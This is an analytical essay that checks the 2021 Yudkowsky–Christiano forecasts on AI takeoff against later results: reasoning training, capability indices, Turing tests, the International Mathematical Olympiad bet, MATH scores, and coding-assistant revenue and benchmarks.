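2. The program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each attempt gets a score A = (r − m)/s, where m is the average reward for the group of attempts and s is the standard deviation.
4. Training makes every fragment of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

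If two attempts out of eight succeed, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so the successes score +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing, so the method works only on problems the model can already solve occasionally. The method doesn't require examples of how to reason. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try again when it got stuck, and its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, rose from 16% to 71%.

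Christiano can claim this as a success. The network was still DeepSeek-V3, with the same number of layers, and only the training objective had changed, which is almost exactly what he had said would be enough. DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at about $300,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the underlying model.

Yudkowsky can claim it too, because he had said GPT-5 would need a change that let it "do a different thing". A model that can spend an hour on a problem, abandon a bad approach and start again seems to do something GPT-3 could not. His verdict on the fourth suggestion in the table also supports his case. A chain of reasoning is a long series of random choices, and DeepSeek's method descends from REINFORCE, the learning algorithm Christiano had named. Christiano may well have been thinking of choices hidden inside the network, so the match isn't exact.

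How much reasoning training improved the models is more informative than what to call it. Christiano had suggested asking whether new ideas merely save the equivalent of a factor of 10 to 100 in computing power, or do radically better. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model to date without reasoning training. Andrej Karpathy, who used to work there, put its training computation at about ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI's published scores allow a rough comparison:

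| Model | AIME, 2024 questions | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 37% | 63% |
| o3-mini, a small reasoning model | 87% | 15% |

Converting each AIME score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) allows gains at different levels to be compared. On this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 1.73 higher than GPT-4o, and o3-mini scores 4.21 higher than GPT-4o. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.73, o3-mini's gain is equivalent to about a 270-fold increase. This estimate is crude, since it relies on one exam and ignores the extra computation that o3-mini does while answering. But it is far more than fourfold, and Christiano had said that within a few years even a fourfold gain from a clever innovation would be very surprising to him. o3-mini's gain was far from general, since it did much worse on factual questions than either GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

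He could object that this came from years of work by many people, not one clever idea. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that giving a model a few examples of written-out reasoning raised its score on school arithmetic problems from 18% to 57%. Other groups soon began training models on their own successful reasoning. DeepSeek also caught up with o1 in only about four months.

It's also unclear how far reasoning training creates new abilities. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models without reasoning training, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the same models with it. This suggests that the training had mostly taught the models to find solutions they could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every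 attempt.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its effort from enlarging the network to reasoning training. For a time, then, the leading developer stopped relying on more layers, as Yudkowsky had expected, though it turned to a new training objective rather than a new architecture. The models of 2026 apply the same approach to a wider range of tasks, including long ones that involve operating a computer. Christiano correctly predicted what kind of change would work but underestimated how large the gain from a single change could still be.

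### Trend lines

Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one index of capability. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Because a model is usually run on many tests, Epoch can estimate C, D and α together and compare models that have few tests in common.

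On this scale, the best models improved by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. METR, a group that evaluates AI, found a similar acceleration in the length of software tasks that models can complete, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 and about every four months from 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that progress on its own version of the capability index had sped up again with a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

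The indices show the trend line getting steeper, with several companies following it closely. If someone had discovered a compact core, you would expect one model to land far above that line. The steepening trend fits Christiano's view better, since he expected progress to accelerate without one project leaving all the others behind. But an index that averages many tests will hide a jump in one ability, and there was a jump in the ability Yudkowsky cared about most.

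François Chollet, then at Google, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule. GPT-3 scored 0% and, four years later, GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, and the version it later released scored 53%, but both scores were far above the earlier trend. Chollet's group published a harder set in March 2025, on which o3 scored about 3%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% on it the following February.

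A gradualist looking at the scores from 2020 to mid-2024 would not have forecast this. It also fits Yudkowsky's prediction that the time between AI first managing a task and overtaking people at it would keep shrinking. But it doesn't fit the idea that such an ability brings all the others with it, because the models that solved these puzzles still made elementary mistakes elsewhere, and nothing drastic followed.

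### What the models still lacked

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried to measure general intelligence directly. They scored models on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. On reasoning about unfamiliar problems, GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 7. Both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories.

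That zero reflects how developers build language models. Training changes the parameters, but ordinary use does not, so anything new a model works out today is lost by tomorrow unless someone saves it. Products now keep notes between conversations, which partly makes up for this without changing the parameters.

Language models also need far more practice than people do. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have logged millions. It suggests that evolution may have optimised people specifically to learn from few examples, and that "sample efficiency" is probably a crude label for a mix of different abilities. If so, there may be no single missing part to discover.

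In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. But when they trained the same model on mathematics alone using different methods, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over fairly well to other subjects, while training it to copy worked solutions often made it worse at them. So a model can learn some general reasoning skill in one field and use it in another, but this skill transfers much less freely than Yudkowsky's core would.

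### The Turing test

Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought that AI would not pass a properly run Turing test until drastic change had begun, so an earlier pass would count against both of them. Yudkowsky meant what he called "the End Times", and Christiano meant the first four-year doubling of world output.

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is which. Turing's criterion was whether judges would be wrong as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the pass mark people often cite, fooling 30% of judges for five minutes, was only his forecast for about the year 2000.

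In 2021 Cotra asked what would make a Turing test competent, since a chatbot could probably already fool someone for a few minutes. Christiano wanted judges who were about two standard deviations above average at the task (roughly the top 2% of people), tried hard to win, and had several rounds to learn what worked. He also wanted the human participant to be fairly clever.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, have run the best-known Turing tests of language models. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) described a more controlled experiment, in which GPT-4 passed 54% of the time. In both experiments, judges talked to only one partner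 at a time.

The next experiment used Turing's arrangement of a judge and two partners. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that judges who talked to a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. The researchers had told both models to act like a shy young person who uses slang. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5's figure fell to 36%. Bergen said in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

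A later version of the study included 15-minute conversations, and models could pass at that length too, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finland but cautions that the same model might not pass in other social settings.

Christiano's test would be much harder. The judges in San Diego were ordinary students and paid online volunteers. Most made small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. The 2023 experiment also found that judges detected AI more accurately if they knew more about language models or had played more games, and Christiano wanted to give judges both advantages. When Sharon Temtsin and colleagues ran a test with no time limit, all but one of their judges identified GPT-4 Turbo correctly. That model is now old, and a current one might do better.

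Failing a competently run Turing test would be weaker evidence that an AI lacks intelligence than it seemed in 2021, because a judge can now catch an AI by asking for something that no person could do so quickly. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that humans can't pass for AIs either, since nobody could pass as a calculator by reading an arithmetic book. According to *RogueAI* (2026), models routinely pass casual versions of Turing's game, but few researchers regard this as evidence of intelligence in any strong sense.

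Christiano had also proposed an easier test, in which a judge talks to the AI for an hour to see whether it is as smart as a person. Yudkowsky thought GPT-6 or something like it might pass, though "by fooling the humans more than by being smart". He expected that model to contain at least one major architectural change from GPT-3. The best models of 2026 would very likely pass this test, and fooling people no longer seems enough to explain why, because they also do difficult work that others can check. Their makers publish so little about their designs that outsiders can't tell whether Yudkowsky was right about the architecture.

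### Do language models refute a threshold?

After publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in the book's online supplement. There they answer "Probably" to the question "Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?" They grant that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view, but reply that a nuclear chain reaction does too until k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, passes one.

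The argument about chimpanzees has changed since 2021, when Yudkowsky rejected brain size as the main reason for human intelligence. The supplement says that human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzees', and that humans are basically running "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". It says that AI might need only a similar enlargement to cross the threshold, or might need a new architecture and a decade of research.

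Size alone has not had that effect so far. By the supplement's figures, the GPT models grew from 1.5 billion parameters to perhaps 1.8 trillion in four years, which is equivalent to multiplying a model's size by 3.5 more than five times. Each model was clearly better than the last, but none separated from the others as humans did from apes. The threshold could still lie higher, and the supplement says that nobody knows where it is. As long as that is true, smooth progress can't be strong evidence against a threshold.

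One critical review complained that the book gives the idea of an intelligence explosion only two sentences in its introduction, even though progress in neural networks has been continuous and fairly predictable for years. The supplement answers that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect the main argument, which requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people. Thresholds matter because they leave less time to react.

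This is a much weaker claim than the FOOM of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky defended in 2008. A former MIRI employee recalled on LessWrong that people there had expected AI to go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Another commenter replied that language models had gone from barely reasoning to winning olympiad gold medals in eight months, and might surpass human understanding within a couple of years. Both that pace and Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by most people's standards.

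Some people still defend a sharp threshold. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, whose author does not claim to speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, argues that a system either is an AGI or isn't, with nothing in between, and that anything short of AGI lacks truly transformative abilities, however impressive it looks. One critic agreed that universality, the ability to go on learning without limit, might be all or nothing, but denied that reaching it would cause a jump in capability. He suggested that language models may already be universal but too weak at everything else for anyone to notice. This is close to what Christiano argued in 2018.

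The supplement suggests more specifically that poor long-term memory and the inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something might "click" once developers fix them. If a model that learns from its own work suddenly improved at tasks nobody had trained it on, well beyond what its other abilities would suggest, Yudkowsky would have a good case. If memory instead works badly at first and each version is a little more useful than the last, progress will look much more like Christiano's account.

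## The mathematical olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano's clearest numerical disagreement was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. Contestants attempt six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Every answer must be a proof, which graders mark out of 7, so a perfect score is 42. According to Epoch AI's (2025) preview of that year's contest, roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold medals. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five were needed in the other seven.

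### How 1% became 8%

The subject came up in November 2021, in the comments under Yudkowsky and Christiano's first log. Christiano had said that theorem-proving might be a useful early indicator, because it shows what large models can do without billions of dollars of training infrastructure. Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic about theorem-proving than Christiano was. He expected impressive demonstrations, though he didn't expect it to make money.

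Christiano planned to forecast by drawing "straight-ish lines" through results such as those of GPT-f, a language model that OpenAI had trained to write formal proofs. He first guessed, almost without thinking, that an AI gold medal was "significantly more than 5 years away". He expected that in five years automated provers would solve about 10% of the problems on the olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities. Yudkowsky suspected that the field was one trick away from much faster progress, as Go had been before researchers combined neural networks with tree search. He said he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024.

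Christiano first put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, then raised it to 2%, and he gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. Another commenter reported that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about 8% by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. He later said he had been handed a Metaculus forecast, thought "lol wut" and doubled it. So the 16% came from a hunch that other people were too confident, rather than from his ideas about general intelligence.

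Christiano's first forecast of 4% relied on his memory of the olympiad, where he had competed in 2008. When he looked at recent contests, he found that four problems were enough for gold more often than he had thought. Ten past olympiads were rated in the same thread: two as possible for a very impressive prover, four as tough but possible, and four as unlikely. An AI would also have four attempts between 2022 and 2025, and one year's problems might happen to suit a machine. He raised his forecast to 8%, although nothing about AI had changed in the meantime.

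He was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problems, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at any of the four olympiads. He wrote a rule for choosing that problem in advance. The rule selects problem 6, unless problem 6 is geometry, or problem 6 is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In those cases it selects problem 3. The exceptions reflect the fact that computers can often solve geometry and some kinds of algebra by lengthy calculation, while combinatorics tends to require an original idea.

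He also thought an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems. Together with his 8% estimate for gold, this implies about a 1.6% chance of a perfect score.

### One bit against an eighth of a bit

Christiano (2022) restated the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that February, after OpenAI announced that a new prover had solved some olympiad problems. Nobody staked money. The winner would gain credibility, which Christiano measured by comparing the probabilities he and Yudkowsky had assigned to the actual result.

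Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did (0.16 versus 0.08), so he would score one bit better than Christiano if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would score roughly an eighth of a bit better, because he gave that outcome about 1.095 times the probability that Yudkowsky did (0.92 versus 0.84). Christiano would need almost eight gains of that size to offset a one-bit loss.

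The terms were still fair, because both men thought Christiano would probably win. Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits by his own figures, and Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 by his. But they had found only one question of this kind, and one was unlikely to settle much. In the earlier comments, Christiano had imagined eight such questions, each with his probability at 4% and Yudkowsky's at 12%. If none of the eight events happened, Christiano would be ahead by a factor of (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky would be ahead by a factor of 3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷, or about 1.6 (Christiano said 1.5). If two happened, Yudkowsky would be ahead by a factor of more than 5.

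Christiano first wrote that an AI winning gold should double the weight an observer gives to Yudkowsky's opinion. A commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 made more sense, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano basically agreed and moved the claim to a footnote.

He also wrote that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change multiplies the odds by 2.3, so it would move him towards Yudkowsky's conclusion by slightly more than the one bit. He reasoned that such an early gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff, rather than "a slow march of smooth ML scaling".

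However, he didn't think the result would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Few people had worked on theorem-proving, it had little economic importance, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. If an AI won gold in only some of the four years, without solving the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction, but less.

Other commenters disagreed about whether the hardest problem was also harder for a machine. One pointed out that problem 3 of 2005 has a one-line proof for software with the right algebraic tool. Another, who had sat on the jury of a similar competition, said that in 2015 a specialised program might have solved the five easier problems without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano thought both points had some merit. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the problems, but a rule fixed beforehand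 left less room for argument.

### AlphaProof's silver medal in 2024

DeepMind came close in July 2024, with a system called AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and another called AlphaProof for everything else. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It worked roughly like this:

1. People translated the problem into Lean. If the problem asked for a number, AlphaProof generated hundreds of possible answers and ruled most of them out with counterexamples.
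2. A neural network suggested steps for a proof, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explored the promising ones.
3. Lean checked the result, and training rewarded the network for complete proofs. Before the contest AlphaProof had practised on about 80 million Lean problems, which another model had produced from about a million ordinary ones.
4. If a contest problem was too hard, AlphaProof made up variations of it and trained on those until it could solve the original.

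Together, the two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Another point would not have won the bet, because AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem. Epoch AI thinks the time is not very relevant, since engineers can usually speed up a system that already works.

AlphaProof failed on problems 3 and 5, both combinatorics, but solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. Christiano counted problem 6 as the hardest by default, so under that default AlphaProof would have solved the hardest problem, though not within the time limit. But his rule used problem 3 instead when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were here.

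Problem 6 concerned functions that satisfy a certain condition. People solve it by proving more and more general facts about these functions, whereas AlphaProof applied the condition repeatedly in a long case-by-case argument. Epoch AI doubts that this style of reasoning would work on most interesting mathematics, so the exception excluded the kind of problem Christiano meant it to exclude, and he did not escape by luck alone.

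### Two golds in 2025

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's olympiad. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reports that the model scored 35 points, and that three former medallists graded each proof independently and agreed on the marks. The model had no internet access or other tools, and it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, the same as the pupils. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI described its methods as general-purpose, with nothing built specifically for the olympiad.

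Two days later Google announced that a version of Gemini Deep Think had also scored 35, and that the olympiad's own graders had marked its work. It solved the same five problems and missed the same one, as Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Gold required 35 points that year. Five contestants had perfect scores, so the best students still outscored both models.

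The problem that both models missed was number 6, on combinatorics. Christiano's rule therefore gives the following result:

| Olympiad | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Problem the rule selects | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | 3 | Not solved |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | 6 | Not solved |

No AI came near gold in 2022 or 2023, so the event Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so Christiano gets no credit for being right. Christiano had also guessed that Yudkowsky might put the chance of a perfect score at 50% or more if an AI won gold. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50%, the missed problem would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 1.6 (0.8/0.5), cancelling about two-thirds of Yudkowsky's one-bit advantage.

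### What counted as a win

The forecasts referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Its rules require the AI to be open source before the contest starts. Yudkowsky rejected this condition as soon as he saw it, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and Christiano didn't care about it either. The condition later mattered because OpenAI and Google both kept their models private. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) still has the open-source requirement in its title. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that reached gold level on the 2025 problems, but only in November, four months after the contest.

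The dates also caused confusion. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's final wording required an AI built before the olympiad it attempted. Traders on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a new model's solutions to the 2024 problems would count. One thought they should if the developer could confirm that the model had never seen the problems. Another replied that an AI built after the contest didn't meet the terms, regardless of whether it had seen the problems.

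Christiano answered that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. He accepted proofs in Lean or in ordinary language, but he gave no partial credit and kept the contestants' time limit. The developers had to write the software, build the computers and choose the settings before the contest. They could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. Christiano said he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed a win for a later attempt on the 2025 problems, but that the claim would be "not crazy". He would have given a forecast that allowed later attempts a probability of about 10%.

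None of this affected the outcome. Both companies had five complete solutions within days of the contest, and according to a comment under Christiano's 2022 post, the market resolved to yes with his confirmation.

### How much the gold showed

Yudkowsky won his bit, but not necessarily because of his views about a core of general intelligence. One commenter in 2022 took his side "for different reasons than him". Christiano replied that most people working in deep learning would probably take Yudkowsky's side too, and go higher than 16%. He said this made him uneasy, and that he would have liked Yudkowsky's position to be the more unusual one. Christiano also noted on Manifold that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with, which was likely to be one of Christiano's worst.

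Christiano also explained his low number by saying that people tend to overestimate how hard their own subject is for a machine. But he didn't think this was the main reason his forecast was doing badly. Before the 2025 contest, he already judged that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That much progress is roughly what it would take for an event he had put at 8% to happen.

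Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold depended heavily on which problems came up. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale that rises in steps of 5. The models solved five problems, rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and missed one rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The contest had no problem rated 35 or 40, so it didn't test whether the models could solve one.

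The solutions didn't reveal much new ability either. Problem 1 becomes easy once you see that removing a line from the side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen explains this in a sentence, while both models used paragraphs of algebra. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI, because each model submitted one answer per problem and got five right without a gap in the logic. A computer can't check a proof written in ordinary language, so their success suggested that models could learn to meet standards that only people had been able to apply.

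This is a good argument about what someone following the latest models learned in July 2025. But the same group's preview had given only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a qualitatively creative solution. Both models solved problem 3, which was unusually easy for a problem 3. The bet was also about what people could foresee in 2021, when almost everyone was too cautious. Traders had bid the market above 80% early in 2025, so most of the surprise had already happened by then.

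The way AI reached gold seems to fit Christiano's view better than his forecast did. AI went from silver to gold in a year, and at least three companies solved the same five problems in 2025 (the third was the start-up Harmonic, which used Lean). No project had a decisive secret. Yudkowsky's hunch about a trick like tree search describes AlphaProof rather well, but language models with reasoning training won the first golds. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman said he would believe he was in the Eliezerverse if one local discovery, with far more impact than the transformer, caused a huge jump on university contest problems. Reasoning training is the nearest thing to such a discovery, but several laboratories had it within months.

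Yudkowsky did better on the question of warning. He had asked whether Christiano would be able to say "for all I know the IMO challenge could be won in 4 years" more than four years before it happened. Yudkowsky thought people can usually rule things out only about two years ahead. Christiano expected to become less confident as AI got closer, and said four years was a short horizon for such a neglected field. The golds came three years and eight months after this exchange. Christiano's first answer of well over five years was too long, though his 8% forecast did allow for this timing.

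### The MATH forecasts

Forecasters made a bigger mistake about MATH, a set of 12,500 questions from school competitions. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2021, the best model scored 6.9%. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist scored 90%.

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on the MATH benchmark in the summer of 2021. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in 2024.

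Steinhardt also had his student Alexander Wei make a forecast. Wei predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By then he was at OpenAI, and he announced the gold medal, as *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records.

Fast progress on MATH doesn't by itself favour sudden jumps. Minerva was a large language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, and it wrote out its working when answering problems. That is close to Christiano's account of scaling up familiar methods in a neglected area. But predicting mathematical ability from smooth trends in 2021 required knowing which trend to use, and the paid forecasters didn't know that.

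### A shorter passage through the human range

Yudkowsky predicted that AI would pass through the range of human ability faster and faster, but this never became a bet. In his September log with Christiano, he said that Christiano's view ought to predict that the time taken would stay constant.

Mathematics extends the trend beyond board games, though somebody has to choose where each passage begins and ends:

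| Field | AI reaches strong amateur or student level | AI passes the best people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1983 | 1997 | 14 years |
| Go | 2012 | 2016 | 4 years |
| Contest mathematics | June 2022 | November 2025 | 3½ years |

The row for mathematics starts when Minerva outscored the doctoral student on MATH. It ends when DeepSeek's open model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, the leading contest for North American undergraduates, where the top human score was 90. DeepSeek used a lot of computing power and the problems were a year old, so a stricter judge might choose a later end date. The time between these two dates was shorter than in Go, but not by enough to be sure of a trend.

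Research is a more interesting test because nobody knows the answers beforehand. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a minor open problem posed by Paul Erdős, with very little human help. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that the best mathematicians had failed to resolve since 1859. The progress from a modest original result to this one took ten months, or almost three years if counted from December 2023, when DeepMind's FunSearch improved a known result in combinatorics by searching through computer programs.

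AI could have gone from the level of a good amateur to that of the best human in about three years without anyone discovering a core of general intelligence. Suppose this improvement always requires the same increase in effective computing power, meaning hardware adjusted for better methods. If effective computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 650-fold in 14 years. If larger budgets and better methods together multiply it by ten every year, the same growth takes less than three years. A gradualist who expected investment in AI to grow could therefore also have predicted that AI would pass through the human range faster.

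Shulman had also pointed out in the September log that AI took decades to cross the human range in many fields where people kept working on it, which he counted as evidence for smooth progress. The figures from mathematics weaken that argument for the 2020s, when the rate of investment was very different.

### Odds on the Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky had raised the Riemann hypothesis himself on 22 September 2021, while looking for an event that could support his view before the world ended. He thought a machine proof might come well before the most dangerous AI, and he liked the idea of being able to say "SEE!" a year or two before the end. But he also worried that the problem might be "unfairly targetable" by existing methods, in which case a proof would not be a sign that AGI was near.

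Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if there was a relatively long time left, and 40% if there were about five years. These are different events, but if Yudkowsky's higher figure also applies to a proof before rapid growth, the ratio of his probability to Christiano's is 0.65/0.33, or just under 2. The proof came while world output was still growing at about 3% a year, so it would count in Yudkowsky's favor about as much as the olympiad result.

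Christiano would not have accepted it as a sign of the Eliezerverse. Two days later he said that a proof before rapid growth was "not that surprising", because he wasn't sure where formal mathematics would fall in the order of useful things AI might do. He guessed somewhere in the middle, and perhaps earlier because it resembles board games. Lean can check a proof within seconds, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. An AI can therefore practise on millions of problems without waiting for a customer, regulator or laboratory, which it can't do in most economic work.

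## Coding assistants from Codex onward

Coding looked like a good subject for a bet because a computer can test a program almost as easily as it can check a proof, and people pay far more for programs than for proofs. OpenAI had opened Codex to outside developers five weeks before Yudkowsky and Christiano's first debate. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, was already using Codex in Copilot, a free preview that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed.

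Yudkowsky said that Codex had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, and he expected further jumps and some outside imitators. Christiano replied that these models improve continuously as developers make them larger. He thought the size of a jump depends mostly on how early someone releases a first version, and that people usually do so before the product matters much. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before anything drastic happened.

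Christiano also thought Codex's value would be modest compared with the cost of the research, rising quickly to under $10 million a year and then doubling every year. Yudkowsky seemed to him to be saying that anything could happen, in which case Yudkowsky ought to be surprised each time the boring thing happened. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this description of his position. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

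Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to a bet about Codex in their logged discussion. Yudkowsky said he might let Christiano bet on one particular path for Codex while he took "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on whether a number would land above or below a threshold, since only big jumps in value would surprise him more than they surprised Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano would win if income from Codex followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier, but neither knew how to measure jumpiness. Christiano also worried that programmers' slow adoption might hide real jumps in ability, and Yudkowsky worried that competing sellers might earn much less than their products were worth.

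### Revenue from 2021 to 2026

If Christiano's forecast starts at $10 million in 2021, yearly doubling gives $320 million in 2026. Companies mostly publish annual rates, which multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve:

| Date | Forecast for the year, at most | Approximate annual rate of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $40 million | Copilot, $100 million |
| July 2024 | $80 million | Copilot, at least $200 million |
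| November 2025 | $160 million | Cursor and Claude Code, $1 billion each |
| February 2026 | $320 million | Cursor, $2 billion; Claude Code, $2.5 billion |

The Copilot figures are estimates. Microsoft said in October 2023 that Copilot had more than a million paying users, and the cheapest subscription cost $10 a month. In July 2024 it said that Copilot had become a bigger business than all of GitHub was when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Cursor is a code editor from the start-up Anysphere. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs programs by itself. OpenAI reused the name Codex for a similar agent in May 2025 and reported more than two million weekly users by March 2026, but it did not say how much they paid.

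Revenue grew much faster than Christiano forecast. Cursor and Claude Code together were bringing in $4.5 billion a year by February 2026, about 14 times his figure. Reaching that from $10 million in September 2021 takes almost nine doublings, or one every six months.

Revenue growth looks smoother for the industry as a whole than for individual products. Claude Code went from a research preview to $1 billion a year in nine months, and Cursor grew tenfold between January and November 2025. These look like the jumps in income Yudkowsky had in mind, and he had said he would look for one in a lightly regulated industry such as coding. Industry revenue, including Copilot's, rose steeply but with no obvious break. It doubled about every five or six months from late 2023 to late 2025, then roughly doubled again within three months.

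Yudkowsky would have won with "literally anything else", but it is hard to say how much credit he deserves because he never gave a range. Suppose both men had centred their forecasts for 2026 on $320 million, with Christiano expecting to be right within a factor of 3 about two times in three, and Yudkowsky within a factor of 10. If their uncertainty followed bell curves on a logarithmic scale, $4.5 billion would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about four, while revenue of exactly $320 million would have favoured Christiano by a factor of two.

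The revenue fits Christiano's broader view better than his own number did. Several companies were selling AI worth billions of dollars a year, each new version was more useful than the last, and nothing drastic had happened. Claude Code would have been worth little without models that cost Anthropic billions of dollars to develop, so it is not a clear example of a small team making a breakthrough, even though it began as one engineer's side project.

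### Scores on programming tests

When OpenAI announced Codex, it also published HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model writes each function from a description, and a program tests the result. Researchers later moved to SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The model has to find the relevant files in a large codebase and change them so that the project's tests pass.

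| Test | Model | Date | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Codex | July 2021 | 29% |
| HumanEval | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 67% |
| HumanEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 92% |
| SWE-bench, original set | Claude 2 | October 2023 | 2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset | GPT-4o | August 2024 | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 73% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 81% |
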